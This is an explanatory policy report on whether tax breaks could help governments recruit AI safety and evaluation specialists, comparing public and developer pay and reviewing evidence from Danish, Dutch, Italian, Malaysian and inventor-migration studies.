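# Can targeted tax incentives build a national AI safety and evaluation workforce?

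## AI safety jobs, what they pay, and the kinds of tax incentive

A targeted tax incentive is a tax cut for a chosen group of workers, or for the firms that employ them, meant to increase a particular kind of work. Governments have offered such incentives to scientists, engineers, athletes and executives, and could in principle offer them to people who test advanced AI systems and try to make them safe. Governments that want to oversee frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time, which come from a handful of developers) need these specialists on their payroll, or at least in their country, but the developers also want them and pay far more.

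No country appears to have tried targeted tax incentives for AI safety staff. Governments have long offered tax breaks to other skilled workers, and economists have studied a few of these closely. Any conclusion about AI safety is an inference from those tax breaks, and its reliability depends a lot on who the AI safety workers are, who employs them and what they already earn.

### Who the workers are

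The AI safety workforce consists of people whose main job is to make AI systems safe, test them for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or oversee their developers. Some are researchers who study why models behave as they do and how to train them to follow human intentions, a problem the field calls alignment. Others run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network unaided. A third group works on policy and oversight, writing guidance, negotiating access to unreleased models and briefing ministers.

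Few people work in AI safety. According to a count from September 2025, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on the non-technical side, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical workforce had grown by about 21% a year. If that pace held, it would number near 750 by late 2026, though that figure is an extrapolation.

The count could be too low or too high. It rests on a list of organisations and an estimate of staff at each, so it measures people at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. It leaves out computer scientists who study the robustness of models in ordinary university departments, as well as many Chinese groups. The figures for the developers (40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI) also look low. But the count includes some broad university centres where only a fraction of the staff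 work on advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, gives some idea of the error. The count lists 50 technical staff there, but its parent department, DSIT (2026), put the number at over 100 in its annual report, published in July 2026. Growth explains some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

Even if the true total is double the count, a scheme that produced 100 more technical specialists would enlarge this field substantially, though 100 people would be negligible in most of the tax schemes economists have studied.

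### The government employers

AISI was founded in 2023 and is part of Britain's science and technology department. It has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, often before release. Its American counterpart is part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre's current name and tasks, which include leading unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre was previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the older abbreviation, CAISI, still appears on NIST's own pages. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI policy, reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in July 2026 that CAISI had about $15 million for the year, while AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

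Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The European Union's AI Office had about 50 people in the September 2025 count.

Eligibility rules limit how much a tax break could help these employers recruit. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* makes US citizenship a condition of employment, so a tax regime for foreign arrivals could help the American centre recruit only Americans returning from abroad. By contrast, UK AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* says the institute can hire almost any nationality for technical roles and will sponsor their visas. Some roles need security clearance, however. The two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A recruit to one of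 these roles on a five-year tax break might therefore spend two of the five years waiting to become eligible.

Tax incentives also depend on there being jobs to fill. At the end of September 2026, none of CAISI's six teams was hiring. AISI had no technical vacancies in November, though it still invited people to register interest. A tax break makes more people willing to take a post at a given salary, but it doesn't help an institute that has no money for the post. The lack of vacancies may be temporary, since CAISI was recruiting in February, but a government considering tax incentives would want to check first whether the institutes are hiring.

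### What the jobs pay

London offers the clearest pay comparison because a government institute and a frontier developer recruit there for similar work. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a standing call for technical staff, lists the institute's whole pay scale, with most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* offers £260,000 to £370,000 for much the same kind of researcher. The bottom of Anthropic's range is about 1.8 times the top of AISI's.

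At the top grade of AISI's pay scale, staff receive a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395, so nearly half of their pay is allowance. The allowance is paid in cash, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary and comes to about £21,600 a year at that grade. The allowance is the obvious alternative to a tax incentive, because it let Britain pay more to the scarce people it wanted for one institute without giving money to anyone else.

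American public pay is somewhat higher and is capped by law. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a CAISI research scientist post at $120,579 to $195,200 in December 2025. Two months later, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) listed $121,785 to $197,200 for designing and running evaluations of American and foreign models. NIST filled that post under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of candidates, citing a "severe shortage of candidates". The top of the December range is the 2025 limit for ordinary federal staff, according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Bonuses can raise the total to $250,600, and the government's personnel office can let a few critical positions exceed that.

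Salaries at the developers start well above that ceiling. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* pays $295,000 to $500,000 plus equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* pays $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity and requires no earlier experience in safety, which suggests that the company is hiring general machine learning talent and moving it into safety work. Anthropic has advertised its alignment science job in San Francisco at $315,000 to $340,000, and in March 2026 the range in its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) was $350,000 to $500,000.

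Google is the exception, as Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) offers $174,000 to $253,000 before equity, a range that overlaps with federal pay. But salary alone understates the gap with federal pay, since shares can make up a large part of developers' compensation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs at AI companies often receive total pay of twice the cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more.

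Losing equity is a second cost, and a cut in wage tax does not reduce it. The America First Policy Institute points out that people who leave a developer for the US government generally have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies. For someone with a large holding in a company whose value is still rising, the gains given up could easily outweigh a few years of lower income tax.

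Still, pay is not the only thing that attracts specialists. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many top industry researchers have looked for university posts at drastically lower salaries because they want freedom to choose their problems and to publish. AISI recruits on similar grounds, offering access to unreleased models and research "without product pressure". When the US government launched its Tech Force, a programme of one- and two-year technical posts in federal agencies, over 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. Expressing interest takes little effort, so the figure is weak evidence of how many of them could evaluate a frontier model. But some specialists will accept a large pay cut, which weakens the case for a tax incentive as much as it strengthens it, since the people most drawn to public work are also the most likely to come without one.

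### Three kinds of incentive

A preferential tax regime taxes a chosen group of workers, usually new arrivals from abroad, less than other residents for some years. The OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly rich countries, found such regimes in at least 24 of its members. South Korea's, for example, is aimed at people somewhat like AI researchers. Foreign engineers and technicians who come to work in research and development get a 50% exemption from income tax. They need at least a bachelor's degree in a field such as science, engineering or medicine, and five years of research and development experience. The exemption first lasted two years, but the government later extended it to five and then ten to encourage recruits to stay.

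Seven other countries charge new arrivals a flat tax rate instead of the normal progressive scale, and some countries let them deduct moving costs. The relief lasts from three to fifteen years and ranges from modest to a 90% reduction. Some programmes cover only foreign income, including the British one in the OECD's survey, which would not have reduced the tax on an AISI recruit's salary.

At least ten countries also set a minimum income, which could exclude public evaluators. Sweden's pay-based route starts at about €9,600 a month. A recruit on AISI's two lower grades, which pay £65,000 to £95,000 a year, would probably fall short, while almost any recruit to Anthropic's London office would earn well above it. Countries can avoid this problem by setting a lower minimum for researchers or none at all, as Belgium and the Netherlands do.

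These regimes are multiplying despite thin evidence. The OECD concluded in 2024 that evaluation had been limited and that the net effect on migration and public finances remained unclear. *Tax Policy Reforms 2026* (OECD, 2026), which surveys changes made during 2025, reports that a significant number of the cuts in personal income tax were meant to attract skilled workers, the wealthy and nationals living abroad. A country that introduced a regime for AI safety staff would be competing with others that already offer tax breaks to skilled workers.

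**An exemption for an occupation.** Workers qualify for this tax break through their job and don't have to relocate. Romania, for instance, exempted its software developers from income tax. The aim is usually to draw people already in the country into a line of work, or to keep them from leaving. The law has to define the occupation, which is hard in a field this new. In December, NIST advertised for a scientist to design AI evaluations under the official job title "IT Specialist". An exemption based on job titles would either miss that scientist or cover many people who maintain government computers.

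**A credit for the employer.** A tax credit lets a company subtract part of what it spends on qualifying work, often mainly wages, from its tax bill. Belgium gives companies credits and deductions for research and development, and it introduced its current tax relief for incoming specialists partly to reinforce those incentives. Several people have proposed a similar credit for AI safety research. This is a problem for a government that wants its own evaluators, because AISI and CAISI pay no tax on profits, and neither do most charities. Unless the state pays the credit in cash to employers with no tax bill, the money goes to the developers, who could use it to bid for the same people.

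### How economists measure a tax break

An evaluator at the top of AISI's pay scale earns £145,000. At the 2026–27 rates for England, she pays about £56,400 in income tax and National Insurance, a contribution on earnings, and keeps about £88,600. Her average tax rate, the total tax divided by total pay, is 39%. Her net-of-tax rate, the share of pay she keeps, is one minus the average rate, or 61%. Her marginal tax rate, the share she would lose from one more pound of pay, is 47%. The marginal rate matters when she decides whether to work extra hours, but the average rate matters more when she decides whether to change jobs or move country, because those decisions affect her whole salary.

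Suppose Britain exempted 30% of new arrivals' pay from income tax. If she qualified, she would keep about £111,800, or 77% of her pay. Her net-of-tax rate would rise from 61% to 77%, an increase of about 26%.

The migration elasticity is the percentage change in the number of workers in a place when the net-of-tax rate there rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 1, a 26% rise in that rate brings 26% more workers of this kind; with an elasticity of 0.5, it brings 13% more. If 100 of them would have come to Britain anyway, 126 come at an elasticity of 1. All 126 receive the tax break, but only 26 are additional workers, meaning people who would not have moved or taken the job without it.

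Gaining some of those 26 specialists may mean a loss elsewhere, which economists call displacement. If 20 of them left the Canadian or Japanese institute, Britain would have 26 more specialists, but the total at public evaluators worldwide would rise by only six. That matters less to a government that wants a national workforce than to one that wants safer AI.

The worker may not keep the whole gain, either. Incidence is how the benefit of a tax break is split between worker and employer, whoever receives it on paper. Suppose the employer cuts its offer from £145,000 to £125,000 because recruits now keep more of their pay. The evaluator takes home about £98,100, still £9,400 more than before the exemption, and the employer saves £20,000. If the employer is AISI, one part of the government has subsidised another. If it is a developer, about two-thirds of the tax break goes to the company.

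Someone at the bottom of Anthropic's London range, on £260,000, keeps about £149,600 after tax. Even if Britain charged the AISI evaluator no tax, she would have only £145,000. A 30% exemption open to both would widen the gap in take-home pay from £61,000 to £73,000, because it would save her about £23,100 a year and the Anthropic researcher about £35,100. Capping the pay that qualifies, or limiting the exemption to public employers, would change that result. Tax relief could still attract people to Britain, but relief on wages cannot by itself make AISI the better-paid choice once they are there.

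The number of additional workers is the hardest of these figures to establish because nobody can observe how many people would have come without the tax break. Comparing arrivals before and after a reform isn't enough, since they may have been rising anyway. Researchers usually use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by the reform with the change in a similar, unaffected group. If eligible arrivals rise from 100 to 160 a year while similar but ineligible arrivals rise from 100 to 130, the estimated effect is 30 additional arrivals a year. The method's weakness is its assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the reform. In Denmark, economists chose a comparison group of foreigners who earned just too little to qualify for the tax break.

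Governments often skip this step. The OECD observes that official statements about these programmes usually count all the tax that beneficiaries pay as a gain, as if none of them would have come otherwise. For AI safety, the step would be hard even for a government that tried. Belgium's earlier regime had about 27,000 active beneficiaries and Denmark's had 9,200 in 2021, enough to distinguish a change in behaviour from random variation. A scheme for AI evaluators might bring in only a few dozen people a year, so one institute starting or stopping recruitment could affect the numbers far more than the tax break did.

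## How far tax breaks draw skilled workers from abroad

The best evidence on whether tax breaks bring in skilled workers comes from Denmark, the Netherlands, Italy and Malaysia. In each country, economists compared people who qualified for a tax break with similar people who just missed qualifying. The studies covered executives, footballers, health workers and graduates in general, and none reports results for AI researchers.

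### Denmark's flat tax for top earners

In 1992 Denmark passed a law that let highly paid foreigners pay a flat tax of about 30% on their Danish salaries for up to three years, instead of around 55% in income tax. The law applied to contracts signed from June 1991. Workers qualified if they had paid no tax in Denmark during the previous three years and earned more than a threshold, which was about €103,000 in 2009. Fewer than 1% of earners in Denmark made that much. Employers had to apply for the lower rate, and about four in five eligible workers got it.

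Foreign researchers qualified for the Danish tax break whatever they earned, which makes them the closest Danish match to AI safety staff. But Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2013), in *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners*, excluded researchers because their method relied on a pay threshold that did not apply to researchers. The study covered only people who qualified through their pay, and a disproportionate share of them came from finance, sport and entertainment.

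The economists used tax and payroll records covering every resident of Denmark since 1980. Throughout the 1980s, about 800 foreigners a year earned more than the equivalent of the threshold. The number reached 2,000 by 1997 and nearly 3,000 by 2005. European countries were opening their labour markets to one another in the same years, so some of these people would have come anyway. To account for this, the economists also tracked foreigners who earned between 80% and 99.5% of the threshold, too little to qualify. The numbers above and below the threshold had moved together for a decade before the law. Between 1990 and 1995, the number above almost doubled while the number below barely changed. Both grew after that, but the number of highly paid foreigners stayed at about twice the level expected from the comparison groups.

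To calculate a migration elasticity from these counts, the economists compared the change in numbers with the change in tax. Highly paid foreigners became about 2.2 times as numerous relative to the comparison groups, while the share of pay they kept rose from about 0.4 to about 0.7, or 1.75 times. Dividing the percentage rises, 120 by 75, gives 1.6. But for changes this large, percentages depend heavily on the starting point. Going from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% rise, but going back is a 43% fall. Economists therefore divide logarithms, which treat both directions alike. Dividing the logarithm of 2.2 by that of 1.75 gives about 1.4. The full regressions, which use yearly data from 1980 to 2005 and count foreigners in several ways, give 1.5 to 2.

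The result held up fairly well in two checks. The economists first treated foreigners earning 90% to 99% of the threshold as if they had received the tax break and compared them with foreigners earning 80% to 90%. The elasticity was 0.1 or less, as expected, since neither group had received the break. Because top salaries might have grown faster than others for unrelated reasons, the economists also looked at the share of foreigners in fixed slices of the pay distribution. This gave an elasticity of about 1.2, which is lower than the main estimate but still large.

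Denmark started with few highly paid foreigners, so Kleven and colleagues think their elasticity is probably larger than a bigger country would see. A tax cut that attracts 1,000 people doubles the number in a country that already has 1,000 like them, but raises it by only 10% in a country with 10,000, which makes the elasticity far smaller. In Denmark, a doubling by 2005 meant roughly 1,500 extra people across the whole economy. The problem would be far worse for an AI institute, where going from ten foreign recruits a year to fifteen would be a 50% rise.

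### How much of the saving employers took

After the Danish scheme took effect, the pre-tax pay of foreigners who qualified for it fell by 5% to 10% relative to that of foreigners who earned too little to qualify. To rule out the possibility that the lower tax simply attracted less accomplished people, Kleven and colleagues followed the same individuals over time. Among foreigners who arrived between 1995 and 2002 and stayed for at least five full calendar years, the pre-tax pay of those with the tax break rose when it ran out in the third year, compared with the pay of those who had never qualified. Foreigners who arrived before the scheme existed had no such rise.

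Pay rose when the tax break ended, whereas a simple model of the labour market predicts that it would stay the same or fall. In that model, firms pay people what their work is worth, so a tax cut leaves pay unchanged or raises it a little, because people work more when they keep more of what they earn. One proposed explanation for the rise is that firms and foreign recruits are hard to match. Once they find each other, they bargain within a range of salaries that both would accept.

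A foreigner who needs €70,000 a year after tax to make moving worthwhile must be offered at least €175,000 if she would keep 40% of her pay, but only €100,000 if a tax break lets her keep 70%. If her work is worth €150,000 to the firm, it can hire her only with the tax break, so she is an additional worker. If her work is worth €200,000, she would come either way, but the tax break lowers the minimum salary she would accept by €75,000, which lets the firm pay her less. When the tax break expires, that minimum rises again and her pay follows.

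After the reform, an unusual number of foreigners earned just over the qualifying salary, a pattern that economists call bunching. Kleven and colleagues found no clear gap in the pay distribution just below the threshold, as there should be if some of these workers had persuaded their employers to raise their pay a little so that they qualified. This suggests that the bunched workers' pay had come down from higher levels, which the researchers read as a sign that employers held most of the bargaining power.

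The size of the pay cut supports a more modest conclusion, that employers took some of the tax cut and the foreign workers probably kept most of it. If the share of pay that workers keep rises from 40% to 70% and their pay before tax falls by 5% to 10%, they still get between 70% and 84% of the combined gain to workers and employers. The economists also admit that a gap below the threshold is hard to detect when people are badly informed or slow to renegotiate. A public institute with a published pay scale would have less room to lower its offers than a Danish bank, though it could place recruits at a lower point on the scale.

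A drawback of following the same people is that those who stayed five years may differ from those who left. The economists also found no effect on the pay of highly paid Danes in the same firms and industries. They had not expected a large one, because so few foreigners arrived.

### A lower threshold in the Netherlands

The Danish results cover the top 1% of earners, but many government evaluators earn less. The Dutch evidence covers ordinary professional salaries. Under the Netherlands' "30% ruling", an employer can pay up to 30% of a foreign recruit's salary free of tax. In 2012 the government replaced the requirement that recruits show scarce skills with a minimum salary of €35,000, which was lower for people under 30 with a master's degree and did not apply to academics. It also cut the maximum duration from ten years to eight and excluded people who had been living within 150 kilometres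 of the border.

Timm, Giuliodori and Muller (2025), in *Tax Incentives for Migrants with Mid-level Earnings*, found that migration more than doubled just above the new salary threshold and did not change below it. An earlier version, Timm, Giuliodori and Muller (2022), *Tax incentives for high skilled migrants*, used national records of more than 220,000 migrants. It found that the number arriving on salaries up to 1% above the threshold rose by 376% compared with the years before the reform. The rise was 148% for salaries up to 5% above the threshold and 108% for those up to 10% above.

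The 376% increase can mislead because it started from a small base. The salary band was only €350 wide, and few people had earned a salary in that range before. The percentage falls as the band widens because the same increase in arrivals is divided by a larger starting number. Arrivals also grew at salaries more than 10% above the threshold, but that growth was not statistically significant.

In the 2022 version of their paper, Timm and colleagues attribute over 8,000 additional migrants between 2012 and 2019 to the 2012 Dutch reform. They calculate that this implies an elasticity of about two, meaning that a 1% rise in the share of income migrants keep after tax increases their number by about 2%. Their published estimates range from 1.6 to 2.7, somewhat higher than most studies of highly paid migrants have found. The reform raised the share of income migrants kept by less than a new 30%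 exemption would have, because some migrants earning above €35,000 had already qualified under the skills test.

These elasticities may be too high, because the people who responded most had little income tax to save. Only the part of a salary above the threshold, which was €35,000 in 2012, can be tax-free. A recruit on €36,000 could therefore receive €1,000 free of tax, and one needed €50,000 to get the full 30%. Yet arrivals rose most steeply just above the threshold. This may be partly because recruits get a full exemption from Dutch wealth tax on foreign assets as soon as they cross it.

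The new rule was also much more predictable than the old one. After 2012, migrants applied sooner after arriving and more firms used the ruling for the first time, so some migrants and firms may have responded to the certainty as much as to the money. If so, an elasticity that attributes the whole rise in arrivals to the net-of-tax rate would overstate the effect of a tax cut. That would be fairly encouraging for a government designing an incentive, since clear rules cost less than tax cuts.

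As in Denmark, the Dutch data have a spike just above the threshold and no gap below it. This suggests that employers reduced some salaries that would otherwise have been higher, and that workers on slightly lower pay did not negotiate raises to reach the threshold. But cutting the pay of people who were coming anyway would not have increased total arrivals. The economists found increases across a wide range of salaries above the threshold and concluded that additional migration explains most of the change, with employers taking only a small part of the gain.

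Because the ruling existed before 2012, the study measures the effect of changing who qualifies, and it doesn't show how many migrants the Netherlands would lose by abolishing the tax break. Its estimate also averages over all professions, so it would look the same if a few dozen AI specialists responded twice as strongly as other migrants or not at all. Since academics qualified at any salary, a comparison around the salary threshold provides little evidence about university researchers.

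### Citizens who return

The only workers from abroad who would be useful to the American testing centre are US citizens coming home, and Denmark's scheme suggests that a tax break would not bring them. Danes who had lived abroad for at least three years could use the scheme and made up about 10% of its beneficiaries. Kleven and colleagues estimated their migration elasticity at no more than 0.1, meaning that hardly any of them came back because of the tax.

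From the end of 2010, Italian graduates born in 1969 or later who came home after at least two years abroad paid income tax on only 30% of their earnings if they were men and 20% if they were women. The tax break was originally meant to last two to four years, but the government kept extending it, and the average returnee received it for about five. A returnee earning €100,000 paid 14% of it in income tax and social contributions, compared with 43% for other residents on the same salary. The average beneficiary's net-of-tax rate rose by 43%.

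*Tax Incentives and Return Migration* (Bassetto and Ippedico, 2026) compares how many young and older Italian graduates returned home before and after 2010. It then makes the same comparison among Italians who had finished only high school and could not qualify for the tax break, because the financial crisis may have changed how many young people returned, whatever their education. The estimated effect of the tax break is how much more the gap between young and older people widened among graduates than among those with only a high school education. This method, called a triple difference, allows young and older graduates to follow different trends, but it assumes that without the tax break the gap between them would have changed as it did among those with only a high school education.

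Before the reform, about 0.83% of eligible Italians abroad returned each year. By the strictest estimate, the reform raised that rate by 39%, which implies an elasticity of 0.91. About a quarter of the eligible people who returned after 2010 would have stayed abroad without the tax break. The effect took a few years to build and became sizable only around 2014, which is plausible because the scheme's duration was uncertain and few people had heard of it at first.

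The economists ran a similar comparison on German social security records, treating Italians who disappeared from the records as having gone home. Eligible Italians became 0.35 percentage points more likely to leave Germany in a given year, close to the 0.3 to 0.4 points in the Italian data. But the normal rate of leaving in the German records was 2.67%, so the increase was only 13%. Dividing 13 by 43 gives an elasticity of about 0.3, a third of the headline figure.

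The Italian starting rate is too low because many Italians never register as living abroad, and the German one includes people who moved to a third country or stopped working. Bassetto and Ippedico sensibly compare the two sources by percentage-point change instead. The 0.91, however, depends heavily on the starting rate, which matters to anyone applying it elsewhere.

Spaniards in Germany provided a useful check because Spain went through a similar double recession but offered young graduates no comparable tax break. Spaniards of the same age and education did not become more likely to leave Germany.

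The German records also include salaries, and they show that Italians in the upper half of the pay distribution responded, even after allowing for their larger tax savings, while those in the lower half hardly did. The people who responded earned roughly €50,000 to €75,000 a year, far less than the top earners in the Danish research. The response was strong in healthcare and slightly stronger in industries that patent a lot. Almost all of it came from Italians living in Europe. Those in the United States did not respond, perhaps because the US taxes its citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, which cancels much of the benefit. That would be a problem for any European government hoping to use a scheme like Italy's to bring AI researchers home from California.

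Tax breaks drew Italians home but not Danes. Bassetto and Ippedico suggest this is because many more skilled Italians live abroad, so there were more people for a tax break to persuade.

Since 2011, Malaysia's Returning Expert Program has offered skilled citizens abroad a flat 15% tax rate for five years. It also waives tax on up to two cars and gives permanent residence to foreign spouses and children. Del Carpio, Ozden and colleagues (2016), in *Global Migration of Talent and Tax Incentives*, studied people who applied in 2011 and 2012. The agency that runs the program wanted applicants to have worked abroad for a minimum number of years that depended on their education, but it did not publish these cutoffs. Reaching the cutoff raised an applicant's chance of approval by about 50 percentage points. The study used regression discontinuity, comparing applicants just short of the cutoff with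 those just past it, who should be alike in other ways.

Approval for the tax break raised the chance of returning by about 40 percentage points among applicants who already had a job offer in Malaysia. Among applicants without an offer, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the evidence on them is weaker. The economists think that people who apply without a job usually want to go home for family or personal reasons and would go anyway, whereas people with an offer are weighing a specific salary. If so, a tax break cannot make up for a lack of vacancies.

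Across all applicants, approval raised the chance of return by 11 percentage points, with an estimated elasticity of 1.2. The flat income tax rate saved the average successful applicant only about 4% of income, because Malaysia's top rate was just 25%, while the tax break on cars was worth about 7%. It is therefore hard to predict from these results what an income tax cut alone would do.

The Malaysian study covers only people who applied, and about 1.5% of potential applicants did so each year. Multiplying the 11-percentage-point effect by 1.5% gives fewer than two additional returnees a year for every 1,000 skilled Malaysians abroad. The Italian estimates imply three or four for every 1,000 eligible expatriates. A government can multiply these rates by the number of its own specialists abroad, which makes them more useful to it than the elasticities. A country with 200 AI safety specialists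 overseas could expect less than one extra returnee a year at either rate. These specialists might respond more strongly than other graduates, but their response would have to be many times larger to staff an institute.

The law firm Skrine reports that Malaysia has extended the programme's application deadline to the end of 2027. Malaysia also issued a new public ruling on the programme this year, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Returning home, returning tax benefits* (2026).

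### Effects on tax revenue

When a government gives new arrivals a tax break, it loses revenue from people who would have come anyway but gains revenue from those the break attracts. In Denmark, the tax rate on highly paid foreigners fell by about half and their number about doubled, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Kleven and colleagues calculated the tax rate that would raise the most money from this group. Under a standard formula, that rate is 1/(1 + elasticity), so an elasticity of 1.5 gives 40% and an elasticity of 2 gives 33%. The Danish scheme charged about 30%, and foreigners also paid VAT on what they spent in Denmark, so the scheme was already close to the rate that would raise the most. The calculation counts only Danish revenue and leaves out the tax that other countries lost when these people moved.

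The same formula gives a tax rate of 38% with the lowest published Dutch elasticity and 27% with the highest. Those rates would be too high if many migrants stayed after the tax break ended, because a lower rate now would then bring in more tax at the full rate later, as Bassetto and Ippedico show. They would be too low if some of the Dutch response was to the certainty of the new rule rather than to the money.

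Malaysia roughly broke even on its programme for returnees. Del Carpio and colleagues estimate a net effect between a loss of $6,900 and a gain of $4,200 per applicant, depending on how they estimate the number of people who returned because of the programme. These figures exclude what returnees contribute to the economy beyond their own taxes, and that contribution is the main reason Malaysia set up the programme.

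Italy's scheme is the slowest to pay off because the tax cut was so deep. Bassetto and Ippedico modelled 4,000 returnees with an average age of 35 and average earnings of about €57,600. They assumed that half of the additional returnees would leave once the tax break ended and that the rest would work until 65. On these assumptions, the scheme needs 22 additional returnees for every 100 who would have come anyway to pay for itself, and they estimate that it attracted 32 to 38. In their model, the government is €181 million worse off after five years, breaks even around year 25 and is €107 million ahead by year 30. Given the statistical uncertainty, the result after 30 years could range from a loss of €97 million to a gain of €312 million.

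The economists couldn't observe how long the returnees stayed in Italy, so they based their assumption about departures on studies of foreigners in other countries. If more than half leave, the gains shrink quickly. They think Italians are more likely to stay than foreigners, which is reasonable, but their data can't test it. In 2019 the Italian government made the scheme more generous, opening it to people without degrees and offering some people up to ten years of relief. It cut the scheme back in December 2023 as its cost rose. New returnees now need a degree and get a 50% exemption for five years, on earnings of up to €600,000.

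## Whether the results carry over to AI researchers

Two studies of inventors are the closest available evidence on AI researchers. They are more relevant than the Danish, Dutch, Italian and Malaysian studies because inventors also have long technical training and many employers compete to hire them. Both studies tracked inventors through patents, which list where each inventor lives. However, the data end in 2000 and 2010, before an AI safety workforce of any size existed, and people who test AI models for a government have little reason to patent anything.

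### Top inventors in eight countries

*Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) estimates how top tax rates affect where the most successful inventors live. The migration elasticity was about 1 for inventors working abroad, but only about 0.03 for those in their home country.

Akcigit and colleagues based these numbers on American patents from 1977 to 2000, according to their 2015 working paper of the same title. They covered Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Switzerland, the UK and the US, and ranked inventors by how often later patents cited their work. The top 1%, whom they call superstars, had 1,019 citations on average, while the median inventor had 11.

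Superstar inventors usually earn enough to pay the top rate of tax and lower-ranked inventors often don't, so the economists could use lower-ranked inventors in the same country and year as a comparison group. A research boom or a new grant programme should attract both groups, but a cut in the top rate should mainly attract the superstars.

The economists converted this into elasticities with a model in which each inventor chooses among the eight countries every year, based on tax rates, expected pay, distance from home, language, and how much patenting each country has in the inventor's field. In this model the elasticity is roughly b × (1 − P), where b is the inventor's sensitivity to tax (about 1.2) and P is the chance that she would live in that country anyway. The elasticity is therefore close to 1.2 for a foreigner considering Britain, whose P is close to zero, and almost zero for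 an American in America, whose P is almost one.

The model assumes that home and foreign inventors care equally about tax, so the gap between the elasticities of 0.03 and 1 comes from how many inventors stay at home regardless. Simple comparisons of countries over time, which don't rely on the model, also give a lower elasticity for good inventors staying at home (0.08) than for the foreign share (0.47).

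Britain is unusual because many of its top inventors leave. Its domestic elasticity was 0.37, more than ten times the average, and its foreign elasticity was 1.23. Cutting Britain's top rate by ten percentage points would have kept about 8% more of its own superstars and attracted 27% more foreign ones. A tax break only for new arrivals would do nothing for British researchers who are deciding whether to leave.

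The foreign elasticity is less certain than the headline figure makes it look. It ranges from 0.63 to 1.04 depending on which lower-ranked inventors serve as the comparison. Inventors also disappear from the data in years when they don't patent, and filling in those years by assumption lowers the top estimate to about 0.6. When the economists ranked inventors by number of patents instead of citations, the effect disappeared. They take this as evidence that tax matters to the best inventors and not simply to the most prolific. That is plausible, but it means the result depends on how they define a superstar. Repeating the analysis with European patents gave 0.76.

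The working paper also covers the researchers whom Kleven and colleagues had to leave out of their Danish study. Most inventors would have qualified for Denmark's tax break as researchers, so Akcigit and colleagues tracked the foreign share of inventors in Denmark. They compared it with a "synthetic Denmark", a weighted mix of other countries, mainly Switzerland, chosen because its foreign share was similar to Denmark's before 1992. After the reform, Denmark's share rose well above that of the mix, implying an elasticity of 0.7.

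The estimate of 0.7 is less than half of what Kleven and colleagues found for highly paid foreigners. Akcigit and colleagues think it is too low, because their data include foreign inventors who had already used up the three years of relief or had little tax to save. It also comes from comparing one country mostly with one other. Still, it is probably the most useful figure here for AI safety, because it measures how researchers responded to a temporary tax break for new arrivals, while the other estimates measure how superstars responded to the ordinary top rate.

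### How the employer changes the response

Inventors respond less to a country's tax rate when their company does much of its research there. In the working paper's estimates, a superstar inventor's response to a country's tax rate falls by about 15% for each extra ten percentage points of the company's patents that come from that country. At that pace the response would reach zero when the company did about two-thirds of its research there, although the estimates are too imprecise to take that figure literally. Inventors outside multinational companies also responded less to tax, perhaps because they could not easily transfer abroad.

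Inventors may accept the tax where their company has its main laboratory because working there is good for their careers. Or the company may decide where they work and give little weight to their personal tax bills. The data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Frontier developers do most of their research in a few places, especially around San Francisco. On this evidence, a researcher at one of them would hardly react to a rise in American income tax. She might react to a tax cut in Britain if her company has only a small office there, since inventors were most sensitive to tax in countries where their company did little research. But that percentage response would apply to a small number of people. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Makes an Inventor a Superstar?*, which draws on the same research, only 4.6% of superstars and 0.6% of typical inventors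 moved between countries.

### Star scientists in the United States

Moving between American states is much easier than moving between countries, and state income taxes vary widely. Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, used this variation to estimate a long-run elasticity of location of 1.8 for personal income tax and 1.9 for state corporate tax.

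Moretti and Wilson defined star scientists as the 5% of inventors with the most patents over the previous ten years. For every pair of states and every year from 1977, they counted how many stars moved from one to the other, relative to how many stayed. Then they checked whether this ratio changed when the difference in tax between the two states changed. Because they compared each pair of states with itself over time, California's lasting advantages, such as Silicon Valley, don't distort the result. Migration shifted only after taxes changed, and the effect kept growing for a few years, as one would expect if people need time to find a job and move.

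The 1.8 figure applies to the flow of movers, which is small compared with the number of scientists already in a state. A lasting 1% rise in take-home pay increases that number by about 0.4% a year. New York cut its top rate from 7.5% to 6.85% in 2006, when it had about 1,100 star scientists. The estimates imply that the cut brought in three more a year, or 30 over a decade.

A comparison of state tax rules convincingly supports the corporate tax result. Some states base a company's tax partly on its payroll in the state, and others only on its sales. Corporate tax affected where scientists went in the first group but had no detectable effect in the second, where employing a scientist doesn't raise the company's tax bill. Akcigit and colleagues, by contrast, found that corporate tax did not help explain which country inventors chose. Neither result matters much to a public institute, which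 pays no corporate tax.

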